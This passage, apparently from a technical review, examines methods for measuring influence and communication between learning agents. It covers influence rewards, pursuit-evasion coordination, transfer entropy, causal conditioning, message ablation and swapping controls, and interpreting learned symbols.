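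An agent can influence another without informing it. In a small test environment, one agent was trapped in a box, and the other could either open the box or go on eating an unlimited supply of apples. Ordinary learners never opened the box, but an agent with the influence reward opened it in 88 per cent of episodes, and its measured influence rose sharply when it did. Opening the box has a large influence because it changes what the trapped agent can do. Jaques and colleagues also acknowledge that an agent might gain influence by getting in another's way.

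### The same reward on a message channel

They expected messages to avoid that problem. In their second experiment, each agent also sent a symbol at every step, and its latest symbol replaced its action in the formula for c. The influence reward trained only the choice of symbols, and only the reward for apples trained the choice of moves. A listener trained in this way has no reason to respond to worthless symbols, so a speaker should gain influence only by sending something useful. In Cleanup, the best setting gave the part of the network that chose symbols no reward for apples.

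The argument is plausible but does not hold everywhere. In the digit task of Eccles and colleagues, rewarding speakers for influence produced no successful runs. Jaques and colleagues add that their agents met repeatedly, so a speaker that sent unreliable symbols would have lost its influence over time. An agent that meets its partner only once does not have this incentive to send reliable symbols.

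Agents with the influence reward collected more apples for most of training and had higher speaker consistency. The higher consistency means little by itself, because moves and symbols came from a network with shared layers. Lowe and colleagues found that this design produced consistent speakers whose messages had little effect on other agents.

The evidence on listening is better. Influence exceeded its mean in fewer than 10 per cent of steps, so listeners mostly ignored the symbols and occasionally responded strongly. An average over a whole episode can hide this pattern, so Jaques and colleagues looked separately at the steps with above-average influence and found high mutual information between the symbols and the listener's next actions. This finding is partly circular, because they had picked those steps because the symbol changed the listener's action.

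Jaques and colleagues also compared 100 combinations of training settings and random seeds. Agents that were more influenced by messages tended to earn more reward, with a correlation of 0.67 in Cleanup and 0.34 in Harvest. The researchers conclude that the messages contained useful information. But a good learning rate could make agents both more responsive to messages and better at collecting apples, which may explain part of the correlation. A more direct test would be to replace the messages within a trained team and measure how many fewer apples it collects.

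### Pursuers without a channel

Grupen and colleagues applied the action-based measure to agents that could communicate only through their positions. Three pursuers chase an evader that is usually faster than they are. The playing field wraps around, so an agent that leaves on the right comes back on the left, and the pursuers can always try again after a failed attack. At each step, every agent picks a heading and moves at full speed. The reward is 50 for a capture and -0.1 for each step without one.

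The evader follows a fixed rule. It takes the heading θ that minimises

Σ (1/rᵢ) cos(θ − θᵢ),

where rᵢ is the distance to pursuer i and θᵢ is its direction. In effect, the evader runs for the widest gap and gives more weight to pursuers close by. If three equally distant pursuers stand to its east, north and west, it runs south.

Slow pursuers that start from random behaviour almost never catch the evader, so they get almost no reward to learn from. Grupen and colleagues therefore started training with pursuers 1.2 times as fast as the evader and lowered their speed in stages to 0.4 times the evader's speed. At the start of training, the pursuers also practised running straight at the evader. Pursuers trained with only one of these aids, or neither, failed.

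They compared the trained team with three others. Greedy pursuers run straight at the evader and ignore each other. "Pincer" pursuers follow a hand-written rule that uses everybody's position to surround it. The members of a teammate-blind team trained in the same way as the main team, but each could see only itself and the evader. The results were:

| Team | Positions a pursuer uses | Success | Direction of attack at capture |
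|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | Its own and the evader's | Drops off at equal speed | Any |
| Teammate-blind | Its own and the evader's | Fails at 0.8 of the evader's speed and below | The same for each pursuer every time |
| Pincer | Everyone's | Fails at 0.8 and below | Any |
| Fully sighted, trained | Everyone's | Still succeeds at 0.5 | A preferred side, with variation |

The teammate-blind pursuers did well enough with fixed roles at equal speed, but when they were slower, they could not adapt those roles to how each chase developed.

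Grupen and colleagues then measured instantaneous coordination between every pair of pursuers and averaged it over whole chases. They reason that a pursuer's action determines its next position, which its teammates see, so the measure should capture influence through position. The fully sighted team reached 0.375 bits per step, while no other team exceeded 0.15. The sighted team's score rose as its speed fell. When it moved at 0.7 of the evader's speed or less, the share of steps with above-average influence rose to nearly 30 per cent, compared with 10 to 15 per cent in most other cases. The researchers conclude that the team had learned to exchange implicit signals and relied on them heavily.

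### Phantom coordination

One result does not fit this interpretation. The greedy pursuers' score also rose slightly as they slowed down, even though they ignored each other. It should have stayed flat, like the score of pursuers that moved at random.

Grupen and colleagues found that greedy pursuers moving at 0.4 times the evader's speed sometimes formed a triangle around it by accident. In one chase, the triangle lasted 60 steps. One pursuer approached from above and one from below. The third was equally far from the evader in both directions around the field, so it kept switching between left and right. The evader zigzagged in the middle until a gap opened. Grupen and colleagues use the term "phantom coordination" for independent action that scores as coordination on the measure.

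The pursuers' headings were related because every pursuer was chasing the same evader. If everyone moves at the same time, a greedy pursuer's heading cannot affect a teammate's heading one step later, because the evader would have to change course first and the teammate could react only one step after that. In that case, apart from estimation error, the greedy team's score must come entirely from the shared target and from what happened earlier in the chase.

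Like the lamp in the corridor, a shared target can produce a high score. Suppose the evader spends half its time north of two pursuers and half south of them, and rarely switches sides. At each step, each pursuer independently heads towards it with probability 0.9. Ignoring the steps in which the evader switches sides, one pursuer's heading and the other's next heading agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82. The mutual information between these headings is about 0.32 bits, not far from 0.375.

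In principle, all of the 0.375 bits could be phantom, because the measure does not condition on the evader. The 0.225 bits by which this score exceeds the other teams' maximum of 0.15 are not necessarily due to signals, since a shared target need not contribute equally to every team's score. A team that keeps a regular formation around the evader may have more closely related headings than one that does not, even when nobody is reacting to a teammate. The rise at low speeds is not good evidence of signals either, since the greedy team's score rose under the same conditions.

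The measure also seems to miss real responses. Members of the Pincer team follow a rule that makes them adjust to their teammates' positions at every step, yet they too scored no more than 0.15. So neither a low score nor a high one shows whether pursuers respond to each other.

Conditioning on the positions of the second pursuer and the evader would improve the measure. Those two positions completely determine the heading of a greedy or teammate-blind pursuer, so the corrected measure would be exactly zero for such pursuers. Any nonzero value for the sighted team would have to come from teammates' positions.

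The comparison between the sighted and the teammate-blind team is much stronger evidence than the measurement in bits. Both teams trained in the same way but differed in whether they could see their teammates. The sighted team succeeded at half the evader's speed, while the blind team failed at 0.8 times the evader's speed. That gap is hard to explain unless the sighted pursuers were using what they saw. Seeing teammates might also have made learning easier without mattering after training, which could be tested by hiding teammates from the trained sighted team.

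The remaining evidence is weaker. The variation in the direction of attack fits a team that adapts, but Pincer pursuers, which respond to teammates, and greedy pursuers, which don't, both attacked from any direction. In recordings, the sighted pursuers made small adjustments as their teammates moved, and sometimes backed away from the evader to keep their formation, which greedy pursuers would never do. The share of high-influence steps adds little because it comes from the same measure.

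It is therefore reasonable to believe that the pursuers informed each other through their positions, but the figure of 0.375 bits does not measure how much. The experiment also does not show whether these positions were signals in the biologists' sense. A pursuer may simply have gone where it was most useful while its teammates took account of that, which would make its position a cue rather than a signal.

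Later work tested for coordination by changing agents' internal estimates. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) used agents whose networks were trained to estimate concepts that people can understand, such as where a teammate is and which way it faces, and then choose an action from those estimates. A researcher can overwrite one estimate and measure how far performance falls. This test distinguished teams that coordinated from teams whose members acted independently. It also showed that the coordinating agents relied heavily on which way their teammate was facing.

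### Conditioning on the past

Transfer entropy improves on instantaneous coordination by taking the second agent's own past into account. In its simplest form it is

T(i → j) = I(aᵢ; aⱼ′ | aⱼ),

the information that i's action gives about j's next action beyond what j's present action already gives. *Influence-Based Reward Modulation for Implicit Communication in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024) uses it as a training reward, which designers can set to encourage influence between agents or to resist it.

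For the pursuers, this would remove only part of the problem. A pursuer's last heading roughly indicates where the evader is, and a teammate's heading can improve that estimate even if neither pursuer influences the other.

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that a permutation test for influence can fail badly. They paired learning agents from separate runs of the same game, so the two agents in each pair had never interacted. They then calculated transfer entropy over 12,000 rounds of training and compared it with the values obtained after randomly shuffling one agent's actions. The test reported influence in all 2,000 pairs in a social dilemma and in 99.95 per cent of pairs in a coordination game, although only about 5 per cent would be expected by chance.

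The agents shared a training schedule, exploring a great deal at first and hardly at all after about 8,000 rounds. An unusual action by one agent is therefore a sign that training is still early, when the other agent also acts unusually. Shuffling removes this pattern, so the real sequences always look more closely related than the shuffled ones. Ignoring small values would not have helped much, because the false values overlapped with those of real links.

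Leaving out the first 8,000 rounds reduced the false alarm rate to 3.05 per cent in the social dilemma but only to 11.8 per cent in the coordination game. Shuffling actions only within short blocks of training time worked in both games, giving rates of 5.25 per cent in the social dilemma and 5.50 per cent in the coordination game. With the same method, however, the rate rose to 9.80 per cent in a version of the social dilemma with four learners instead of one.

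Grupen and colleagues measured their pursuers after training, so they avoided this drift. But the pursuers start each chase scattered and then close in, so pooling all the steps of a chase could create a similar illusion.

The next step is to condition on what agents observe. *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2026) applies two such measures to trained agents in 37 scenarios from popular benchmarks. Action–action coupling is the mutual information between two agents' simultaneous actions given both agents' observations. It detects division of work beyond what those observations explain, but it cannot distinguish a fixed division from one that adapts. Directed action information, which is meant to detect adaptation, measures how much agent i's past reveals about agent j's present action beyond what j's own past reveals, averaged over the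 episode.

Tessera and colleagues found that coordination was common, but often the agents' actions were coupled only at the same moment, with little influence over time. Of the three tasks they studied closely, directed action information was highest in the one where a listener could learn the goal only from a speaker, as expected of a sound measure. But the measure can still indicate influence where there is none. If the scout sees the target one step before the follower sees it independently, the scout's past actions predict the follower's turn, even though the follower learned nothing from the scout.

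Conditioning on too little makes greedy pursuers appear to influence each other, but conditioning on observations can also remove too much. *A Maximum Mutual Information Framework for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that two agents that see the same state and choose their actions independently have zero mutual information once that state is known. The sighted pursuers saw everyone and followed a rule without randomness, so all the positions together determined every heading. Given those positions, their actions share no information, however closely they watch each other.

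### Influence an agent could have

All these measures depend on how varied an agent's behaviour happens to be. The scout that always steps left has no measured influence, even if the follower would copy it the moment it stepped right. van der Heiden, van Hoof and colleagues (2022), in *Reliably Re-Acting to Partner's Actions with the Social Intrinsic Motivation*, therefore measure potential influence, which they call transfer empowerment:

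E(k → j) = max I(aₖ; aⱼ′ | s),

where s is the current state and the maximum is over every policy that agent k could follow. For the follower that copies with probability 0.9, the result is 0.53 bits whatever the scout's habits are. An agent can thus settle on the best action and still earn the full reward, provided its partner stays ready to react.

In the tests, a speaker directed a listener to a landmark. In the hardest task, which had obstacles and landmarks the listener could not see, the listener ended up 0.440 from its target on average, compared with 0.520 without the extra reward and 1.076 with the influence reward of Jaques and colleagues. In the easiest task, the extra reward increased the distance from 0.221 to 0.414. The comparison with the influence reward is not entirely fair because those agents trained with a different, decentralised method. The speaker had no body and acted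 only by sending symbols, so these results do not show how well the measure works for movement.

In *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026) instead use empowerment as a goal for each agent, which tries to maximise control over its own future and treats the others' actions as noise. In a simulated flock, 125 such agents split into two streams moving in opposite directions. None of them aimed to inform or influence another, though each also had a built-in tendency to align with its neighbours. An orderly group pattern is therefore poor evidence of communication, as the greedy pursuers' triangle also suggested.

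### Effects on position and over time

One can also measure an agent's influence on where another agent goes instead of on what it chooses to do. *Influence-Based Multi-Agent Exploration* (2019) rewards an agent for affecting how another agent's state changes, given the other agent's current state and action. This is almost exactly the wrong measure for studying communication. If the scout shoves the follower to the left, the scout's influence is high. If the follower instead sees the scout step left and goes left itself, the scout's influence is zero, because the follower's new position depends only on its own move.

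*MAGIC* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how an agent's action affects its teammates over several future steps. The method replaces the action at one moment in a game with several alternatives and uses a learned model of the environment to simulate what follows. All agents in the simulation respond according to their policies, so a change can spread from one to another. The action's influence is the average difference between the simulated futures of the agent's teammates with the real action and with the alternatives. This detects delayed effects that a one-step measure misses, as when a predator steps aside and a teammate reaches a better position several steps later.

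A predator can strongly influence a teammate by disrupting its route, so Yu and colleagues reduce the reward for influence whenever the team is doing worse than expected. Their agents outperformed earlier methods by an average of 10.1 per cent in StarCraft battles and 26.9 per cent in simpler particle games.

The simulation changes only one agent's action, so a shared target alone cannot produce a positive score. But greedy pursuers would still influence each other under this measure. If one took a different heading, the evader would soon change course, and the other pursuers would follow it. That influence is real, although it passes through the evader and no pursuer looks at a teammate.

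## Separating messages from other agents' behaviour

Agents that can send messages usually also move, so a partner may get the same information from an agent's messages and its movements. Suppose the scout in the corridor walks towards the target and also sends A if the target is on the left or B if it is on the right. The follower sees the scout walk, receives the symbol and always enters the correct room. It could be responding to the symbol or copying the walk, and in ordinary episodes its behaviour would be the same either way.

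### One turn, two explanations

The mutual information between the symbol and the follower's turn is 1 bit whether the follower obeys the symbol or copies the scout's walk, because symbol, walk and turn always agree. Conditioning on the walk gives 0 bits in both cases, because once the scout has walked left, for example, the symbol can only be A and the turn can only be left. To tell the two habits apart, a researcher has to make the symbol and the walk disagree, for instance by letting the scout walk left and replacing its A with a B. The follower then turns right if it obeys the symbol and left if it copies the walk.

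An imperfect scout makes the problem easier. Suppose the scout walks to the target's side in only nine episodes out of ten, its symbol is always correct, and the follower obeys the symbol. When the scout walks left, the symbol is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the turn always matches it. After conditioning on the walk, the message therefore keeps

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits.

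The walk shares 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits with the follower's turn but does not cause it, since the follower would turn the same way if the scout stood still. If the follower had copied the walk instead, the message would have shared 0 bits with the turn once the walk was known. An ordinary record is now enough to distinguish the two habits, but all the evidence comes from the episodes in which walk and symbol disagree, about 100 in every 1,000. Those episodes may also be unusual in other ways. For example, if the scout strays because a crate blocks its path, the follower may be reacting to the crate.

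Conditioning can also reveal communication, as it did when A meant "towards the lamp". Suppose only the scout sees two coin tosses, and the target is on the left if they match and on the right if they differ, so its side is the exclusive-or of two independent bits. The scout reports the first toss with its symbol and shows the second by the direction it walks. The message and the turn share 0 bits on their own and 1 bit once the walk is known. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) uses the term "synergy" for information that variables provide only jointly. The hat code works on the same principle.

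| Scout's behaviour | Follower | Bits shared by message and turn | The same, given the walk | Does changing only the message change the turn? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk and message always correct | Obeys the message | 1 | 0 | Always |
| Walk and message always correct | Copies the walk | 1 | 0 | Never |
| Walk correct 90% of the time, message always | Obeys the message | 1 | 0.47 | Always |
| Walk correct 90% of the time, message always | Copies the walk | 0.53 | 0 | Never |
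| Walk and message each show one toss | Combines the two | 0 | 1 | Always |

A measure that ignores the scout's walk can thus overstate or understate communication. Plain mutual information can be as high as 1 bit when the follower only copies the walk, and it is zero when the follower needs the message every time.

Even a researcher who intervenes on the symbol can miss the exclusive-or code by averaging over episodes before comparing symbols. The follower turns left half the time whether the researcher sends A in every episode or B in every episode. The effect appears only when the researcher changes the symbol within one episode and keeps the walk the same. Jaques and colleagues distinguish an effect averaged over episodes from their influence reward, which compares alternatives within one situation.

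### The causal diagram

A causal diagram has an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly affects. In the corridor, arrows run from the target's side to the scout's symbol and to the scout's walk. The symbol and the walk may each have an arrow to the follower's turn, and the researcher wants to know whether the arrow from the symbol to the turn exists.

The symbol and the turn are also connected through the target. The target causes both the symbol and the walk, and the walk affects the turn, so the symbol can predict the turn even if the follower never receives the symbol. The path from symbol to target to walk to turn is called a back-door path because it starts with an arrow that points into the symbol. Holding the walk fixed blocks this path.

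Holding the target's side fixed also blocks it, but that can be useless in practice. For example, suppose the scout always sends the correct symbol and walks correctly nine times in ten, and the follower obeys the symbol. Given the walk, the message still has 0.47 bits. Given the target's side, it has 0 bits because the scout always sends the same symbol for a given side. Without variation in the symbol, this measure can't show whether the follower listens.

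Lowe and colleagues advise conditioning on every variable that can affect the receiver's action. This was easy in their matrix games, where nothing carried over from one round to the next. In a richer environment, a researcher usually has to hold these things fixed:

- the shared state as far as the receiver perceives it, such as the lamp, the target's shadow or an evader's position;
- the receiver's view of the sender and of other agents;
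- the receiver's memory as it stood just before the message arrived;
- whatever third agents did before the message or independently of it.

Because games often repeat, an agent's memory can produce behaviour that looks like a response to messages. If the target stays on one side for several rounds, the scout keeps sending the same symbol, and the follower may ignore it and return to the room where it last succeeded. This is why Jaques and colleagues held the partner's memory fixed.

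Third agents need more care because they can be either common causes of the behaviour being studied or carriers of a message's influence. If a second scout leads the way to the target on its own initiative, its walk should be held fixed. But if the second scout goes left because it received the first scout's A, and the follower copies the second scout, the message has influenced the follower indirectly, and holding the second scout fixed would hide that influence. Papadopoulos and Psannis describe such a case in a game where each agent sees only how many agents cooperated in the previous round, so any influence between two agents has to pass through that number. Conditioning on the number would remove the influence without showing that it was spurious.

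The order in which agents act also matters. If two agents could each respond to the other's choice within the same step, the diagram would contain a loop, and neither influence could be calculated separately. Jaques and colleagues avoided this in their basic version by having the influencer act first. When influence takes effect a step later, as with delayed messages, every agent can influence every other without creating a loop.

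### Conditioning on a common effect

Holding more things fixed can make a measurement misleading. Suppose the scout always reports the target correctly, but the follower ignores it and turns at random. In 1,000 episodes, each of the four combinations of symbol and turn occurs about 250 times, and the mutual information is zero. If the researcher studies only the roughly 500 successful episodes, symbol A always occurs with a left turn and B with a right turn, so the mutual information rises to 1 bit. Success depends on both the target's side and the follower's turn, so selecting for it links the two even though they were unrelated across all episodes.

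Studying only successful behaviour can make agents appear to coordinate when they don't. Grupen and colleagues looked at the directions of attack in 100 successful chases per strategy. Slow pursuers can hardly catch the evader unless they surround it, so at the moment of capture one pursuer's position would help to predict the others' positions even if they ignored each other. Grupen and colleagues looked at each pursuer's own angle, which largely avoids this problem. Still, a pursuer that attacked from every side but succeeded only from the left would appear to have a fixed role. Including failed chases in the comparison would show whether it had one.

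### Switching off messages, sight or both

A crossed design compares four versions of a team, with the message channel on or off and the partners visible or hidden. The following table gives the best success rate a follower could reach in the corridor if the scout kept its habits:

| Scout's behaviour | Message and sight | Message only | Sight only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walk and message always correct | 100% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
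| Walk correct 90% of the time, message always | 100% | 100% | 90% | 50% |
| Walk and message each show one toss | 100% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

When the walk and the message are both always correct, removing either one does not reduce the team's success. A researcher who tested them one at a time would conclude that the follower needed neither. With the exclusive-or code, removing either one lowers success by 50 points, which is the entire benefit of communicating. The two losses add up to twice that benefit, so one cannot divide a team's success into a share for messages and a share for behaviour.

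In *Two Body Problem*, Jain, Weihs and colleagues (2019) trained teams of two agents in simulated living rooms, with and without messages and with and without sight of each other. The agents had to find a television, stand at least eight steps apart and lift it at the same time. In unfamiliar rooms, messages raised the success rate moderately when the agents could see each other, and much more when they could not. Sight alone gave a higher success rate than messages alone.

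The success rate understated the benefit of messages. Agents that cannot coordinate can still succeed by standing next to the television and trying to lift it until both happen to try at once. Jain and colleagues therefore also counted failed attempts, and moments when both agents could have lifted the television but did not. Agents with messages and sight did better on both measures than agents with sight alone.

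The design has two weaknesses. First, hiding the partners does not remove all coordination without messages. Grupen and colleagues' pursuers settled into fixed roles when they could not see each other, and an invisible partner can still block a doorway. Second, each version trains separately, so the results show what a team can achieve with each route, but not necessarily how a team with both routes works. In the corridor, a follower trained with both might obey the message in every episode, even though a follower with sight alone succeeds 90 per cent of the time.

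### Removing the channel before or after training

With such a follower, the measured effect of messages depends on when the channel is removed. If the pair trains from scratch without a channel, the follower learns to copy the walk and success falls from 100 to 90 per cent. This 10-point drop measures how much the channel helps a team that can learn to do without it. If the researcher instead blocks the channel after training, success falls to 50 per cent because the follower has never learned to use the walk. This 50-point drop measures how much this particular team has come to depend on the channel.

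Blocking the channel after training can also produce a loss when the messages were useless. Lowe and colleagues warn that neural networks are sensitive to unfamiliar input and may fail when all messages become zero, whatever the messages contained. A small network shows how. Let w be 1 when the scout walks left and −1 when it walks right. Let a be 1 when symbol A arrives and b be 1 when B arrives, and otherwise 0. The follower turns left if the score

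w + 2(a + b) − 2

is positive. During training, exactly one symbol always arrives, so the score is simply w and the follower copies the walk. Replacing A with B changes nothing. But if no symbol arrives, the score is w − 2, which is negative either way. The follower now always turns right and fails half the time, although it never used the content of a message.

*Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (2025) relies on a test of this kind. It replaces every message of a trained pair with 0 and takes the resulting fall in success, from 89.4 per cent, as confirmation that the agents use their messages. The objection about unfamiliar input is weaker here than usual, since 0 was one of the pair's ordinary symbols. But whenever the sender would have sent 1, the receiver got a false message, so the fall reflects misinformation as well as lost information.

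Lowe and colleagues recommend training from scratch with and without the channel. This avoids giving agents unfamiliar input but can miss communication, because a team without messages may reach the same reward through a convention. Lazaridou and Baroni object that the two versions also differ in network size. One remedy is to keep the channel and fill it with noise. *Interpretation of Emergent Communication in Heterogeneous Collaborative Embodied Agents* (2021) includes versions whose messages are random vectors and one with no communication. Noise is harmless only if the agents cannot share it. Otherwise, they can use the same random symbol like a coin toss to agree on a side, and the control team coordinates better than it should.

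### Swapping messages

A swapped message comes from another episode, so it looks normal but its content is unrelated to the current episode. Swapping messages does not affect the small network above, which is the correct result for a follower that ignores content. A follower that obeys the message succeeds half the time, because half the swapped symbols are right by chance.

The researcher can take the replacement message from an episode with the same walk, but this works only if walk and message sometimes disagree. If they always agree, every A replaces another A and nothing changes. If the walk is correct only 90 per cent of the time, the procedure changes the symbol in 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 18 per cent of episodes. The follower has already seen all the resulting combinations of walk and symbol, so they are especially good evidence.

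Zhang and Emu's comparison of right, wrong and absent messages also separates the effect of a message's content from the effect of receiving any message. On competition mathematics problems, messages about the problem being solved raised the smaller model's accuracy by 15 percentage points, while messages about other problems raised it by 8.33. The remaining 6.67 points came from content specific to the problem, but with 60 problems that figure is very uncertain (95 per cent interval 0.42 to 12.5).

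*SwarmSafe-Delta* (Zhu, 2026) adds a safeguard against common causes. Several language-model agents prepare a recommendation for an executor, another agent that then chooses one action. Zhu generates the preparatory work once and freezes it. The executor then receives the real message, no message, or a neutral placebo in the same format. Everything that led to the message is identical in the three conditions, so it cannot explain a difference between them. In one set of tasks, the executor broke the rules in 21.4 per cent of cases with the real message, 5.0 per cent with the placebo and 1.0 per cent with no message. Comparing the real message only with no message would have overstated the effect of the recommendation's content by about four points, because the placebo also produced that increase.

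Replacing a message with the wrong one can do more harm than removing it, so the resulting loss does not measure the real message's value. In *LatBridge* (2026), replacing the whole message with one from a similar problem reduced average accuracy on mathematics from 22.7 to 0.4 per cent for one family of models. The paper notes that a wrong message and no message can give different results. A message can also have a strong effect without helping. *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers* (2026) measures a message's effect with the task and the earlier conversation held fixed, then separately checks whether the message corrected the receiver or reinforced an error the agents shared.

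Replacing a message is most informative when the experimenter chooses the new content. In *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, substituting one fact in a message moved the receiver's answer towards the new one. This is the same test as sending B while the scout walks left. A chosen replacement shows the direction of the effect, whereas a random swap may show only that the receiver became confused.

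### Replaying and replacing partners

A researcher can also leave the message alone and change the behaviour around it. For example, the follower could watch a recording of the scout walking left while the live scout, which sees the target on the right, sends B. The recorded scout cannot react to the follower, so any link between their movements must come from the follower's reaction or from something they share. However, the recording soon stops fitting what the follower does. A live scout would wait for a slow follower or step out of its way, but a recorded one walks on, so the follower is responding to a partner that behaves oddly.

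One can also replace the partner with an agent from another training run. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* uses these mismatched pairs as a control. If messages work through a code that a pair developed together, they should give mismatched pairs almost no benefit.

The average score over mismatched pairs can be misleading, however. Suppose half of all scouts use A for left and half use B, and each follower acts on the symbol according to its own code. About half the mismatched pairs then share a code by chance and always succeed, while the others always fail. The average is 50 per cent, the same as for followers that ignore messages and guess. But followers that guess score about 50 per cent in every pair, so the spread of scores across pairs shows whether followers are using the messages.

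An unfamiliar scout also walks in its own way. If a follower paired with an unfamiliar scout fails, it may have misread the symbol, the walk or both. To separate these, the researcher can combine the familiar scout's walk with the unfamiliar scout's messages, then do the reverse.

### Shuffling the record

Researchers often have only a record of past behaviour and cannot intervene. They can shuffle the record to see how high a measure would be by chance. Mutual information calculated from a limited number of episodes is usually slightly above zero even for unrelated variables, so they compare the real value with the values from many shuffled copies.

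The interpretation of the comparison depends on which relationships the shuffle removes. If walk and message always agree, shuffling the symbols across all episodes reduces their mutual information with the turn from 1 bit to nearly zero, whether the follower obeys the symbol or copies the walk. This confirms that symbol and turn are related but does not rule out a common cause. A better control is to shuffle symbols only among episodes with the same walk. With the scout whose walk is correct 90 per cent of the time, this reduces the conditional mutual information between symbol and turn, given the walk, from 0.47 bits to nearly zero if the follower obeys the symbol. If the follower copies the walk, the value is zero before and after the shuffle.

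In Riedl's experiments, ten language-model agents each guess a number, and the guesses must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not see each other's guesses and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. Riedl shuffles the guesses in two ways. One shuffle mixes up which agent made which guess, to test whether particular agents have stable roles. The other shifts each agent's guesses in time, which keeps that agent's own pattern over time but breaks its alignment with the others. Neither shuffle can show whether the agents respond to one another or only to the same feedback, because the feedback influences every agent's next guess and is also the only way one agent's guess can affect another agent.

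Shifting one agent's record in time fails as a test for influence when the agents' behaviour drifts. Papadopoulos and Psannis tried it on pairs of agents that had never met, after ordinary shuffling had falsely detected influence in nearly all of them. Time shifts still gave false alarms in 100 per cent of pairs in one game and 98.2 per cent in the other, because a long shift breaks the match between the two agents' drift, as shuffling does. Giving the agents different exploration schedules would not help, since any two drifting records can appear to show influence.

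Shuffling within short blocks of training time, which brought false alarms down to about 5 per cent, also detected real links well. Papadopoulos and Psannis inserted artificial links of known strength into the records from the social dilemma. At one strength, block shuffling detected 82.5 per cent of them, while conditioning on training time detected 58 per cent. Block shuffling is weaker when one agent affects another gradually over many rounds, because the shuffled blocks preserve most of that trend and the test counts it as drift. No shuffle works for an agent that always does the same thing, because its shuffled record is identical to the original.

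### Conflicts the agents never met

When the scout's walk and message always agree in training, the decisive test puts the follower in a situation it has never met. Let m be 1 for symbol A and −1 for B, with w for the walk as before, and compare two followers that turn left when their score is positive:

- the first follower's score is 3m + w;
- the second follower's score is m + 3w.

In training, m and w are equal, so both scores are 4 or −4 and the followers behave identically. If the symbol says left and the scout walks right, the scores are 2 and −2, and the followers behave differently. Training never rewarded one set of weights over the other, so the difference may come from each network's random starting values. The test correctly identifies which input a follower favours when the two conflict, but this preference never affected the team's reward, and another training run could produce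 the opposite preference. Researchers should therefore test several runs before saying that agents in this environment follow messages.

The follower might also do something unhelpful, such as stand still. This would show that the message can affect it, but not that it normally uses the message to find the target. A useful control is to make an equally unfamiliar change that should not matter, such as placing a crate in an empty corner. If the follower stands still then too, it is probably reacting to novelty. Zhang and Emu use related checks, measuring how closely replacement messages resemble ordinary ones and confirming that replacing a message with itself has no effect.

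Including conflicts between the message and the walk in training would make them familiar, but it would also change the agents under study. If the walk is sometimes wrong and the message never is, training rewards followers for obeying the message. The researcher would then learn how agents handle unreliable movement, but not which signal the original follower relied on.

### Effects that take many steps

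One-step measures miss messages that take effect later. If the scout announces the target's side at the first step and the follower turns only at the fourth, the researcher has to change the symbol at the first step and let the episode run. The researcher should hold the follower's memory fixed as it was just before the symbol arrived, not as it is at the fourth step, because by then the memory carries the message.

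Testing every possible sequence of messages soon becomes impractical, since five symbols over ten steps give 5¹⁰ sequences, nearly ten million. Lowe and colleagues suggest sampling a few messages from the speaker's policy and tracking the behaviour of nearby agents for a limited time. But samples from a perfect scout's policy would never include the wrong symbol, so the researcher has to add it by hand.

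A test that changes messages at only one point during a task could find a large effect or none, depending on the point chosen. In one task in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents*, the first message determines what the other agent should work out, so a message that arrives only at the end is useless. In another task, each agent does better if it first works on its own evidence, and early messages can disturb it.

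Long episodes also contain more chance variation. If the follower chooses its actions partly at random, two runs will differ even with the same message. Using the same random numbers in both runs removes this difference at the start, but it can return once the agents' paths diverge. Zhu could not control the commercial models' random numbers and instead repeated each configuration five times. Because the executor takes only one scored action, Zhu's results do not cover effects that build up over time.

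Finally, a live partner may correct the mistake that a false message causes. Suppose the researcher replaces message A with B, and the follower heads right. The scout sees this and pushes the follower back to the left. The pair still earns its reward, so a comparison of final rewards would suggest that the message had no effect. If the researcher replaces the scout's later movements with a recording, the follower ends up in the wrong room. The researcher can therefore use the live scout to measure how much reward the team loses because of the false message, and the recording to measure how much the follower relied on it.

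## Reading the meaning of learned messages

If a researcher replaces the scout's message A with B and the follower turns the other way, the researcher knows that the message affects the follower, but not what A means. It could mean "the target is on the left", "turn left" or "go where you went last time", and all three could lead to the same turn.

*Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) divides communication into the steps

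M → X → Y → M̂,

where M is the meaning the sender wants to convey, X the signal it emits, Y the signal that arrives and M̂ the meaning the receiver reconstructs. In human communication, both ends depend on context and on beliefs about the other person, so M̂ can differ from M even if the signal arrives intact. For trained agents, one can take M to be whatever fact the message depends on and M̂ to be what the receiver makes of it. Most methods of interpreting learned messages examine only the sender's half.

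### Tables and classifiers

The simplest method is to count how often each message occurs in each state. If the scout sent A 500 times and the target was on the left in 450 of those episodes, translating A as "left" is correct 90% of the time. These counts show what A correlates with, but not how the follower interprets it. The researcher can also count which way the follower turns after A, but a common cause such as the lamp can produce the same pattern, so the researcher still has to change the message and see whether the follower's turns change.

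A table also contains only the categories that the researcher thought of. In the referential game that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, the agents' symbols probably compared shallow visual properties of the photographs. When Bouchacourt and Baroni later gave such agents images of random noise, the agents communicated nearly as well as before. A researcher would naturally list the symbols against the names of the about 500 kinds of object in the photographs, but that table would have no column for such comparisons. If a symbol meant "the darker picture", and the dog was darker than the car in eight of ten pairs, the symbol would appear to mean "dog" with 80 per cent reliability in a table with only the columns "dog" and "car".

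Agents may convey some information by means other than the symbols. In other studies that Lazaridou and Baroni review, agents informed each other through the number of turns they took before ending a conversation, regardless of what they said. Agents also developed separate codes for separate roles. If an agent uses A for "left" in one role and for "right" in another, a table that combines the roles can make A appear meaningless.

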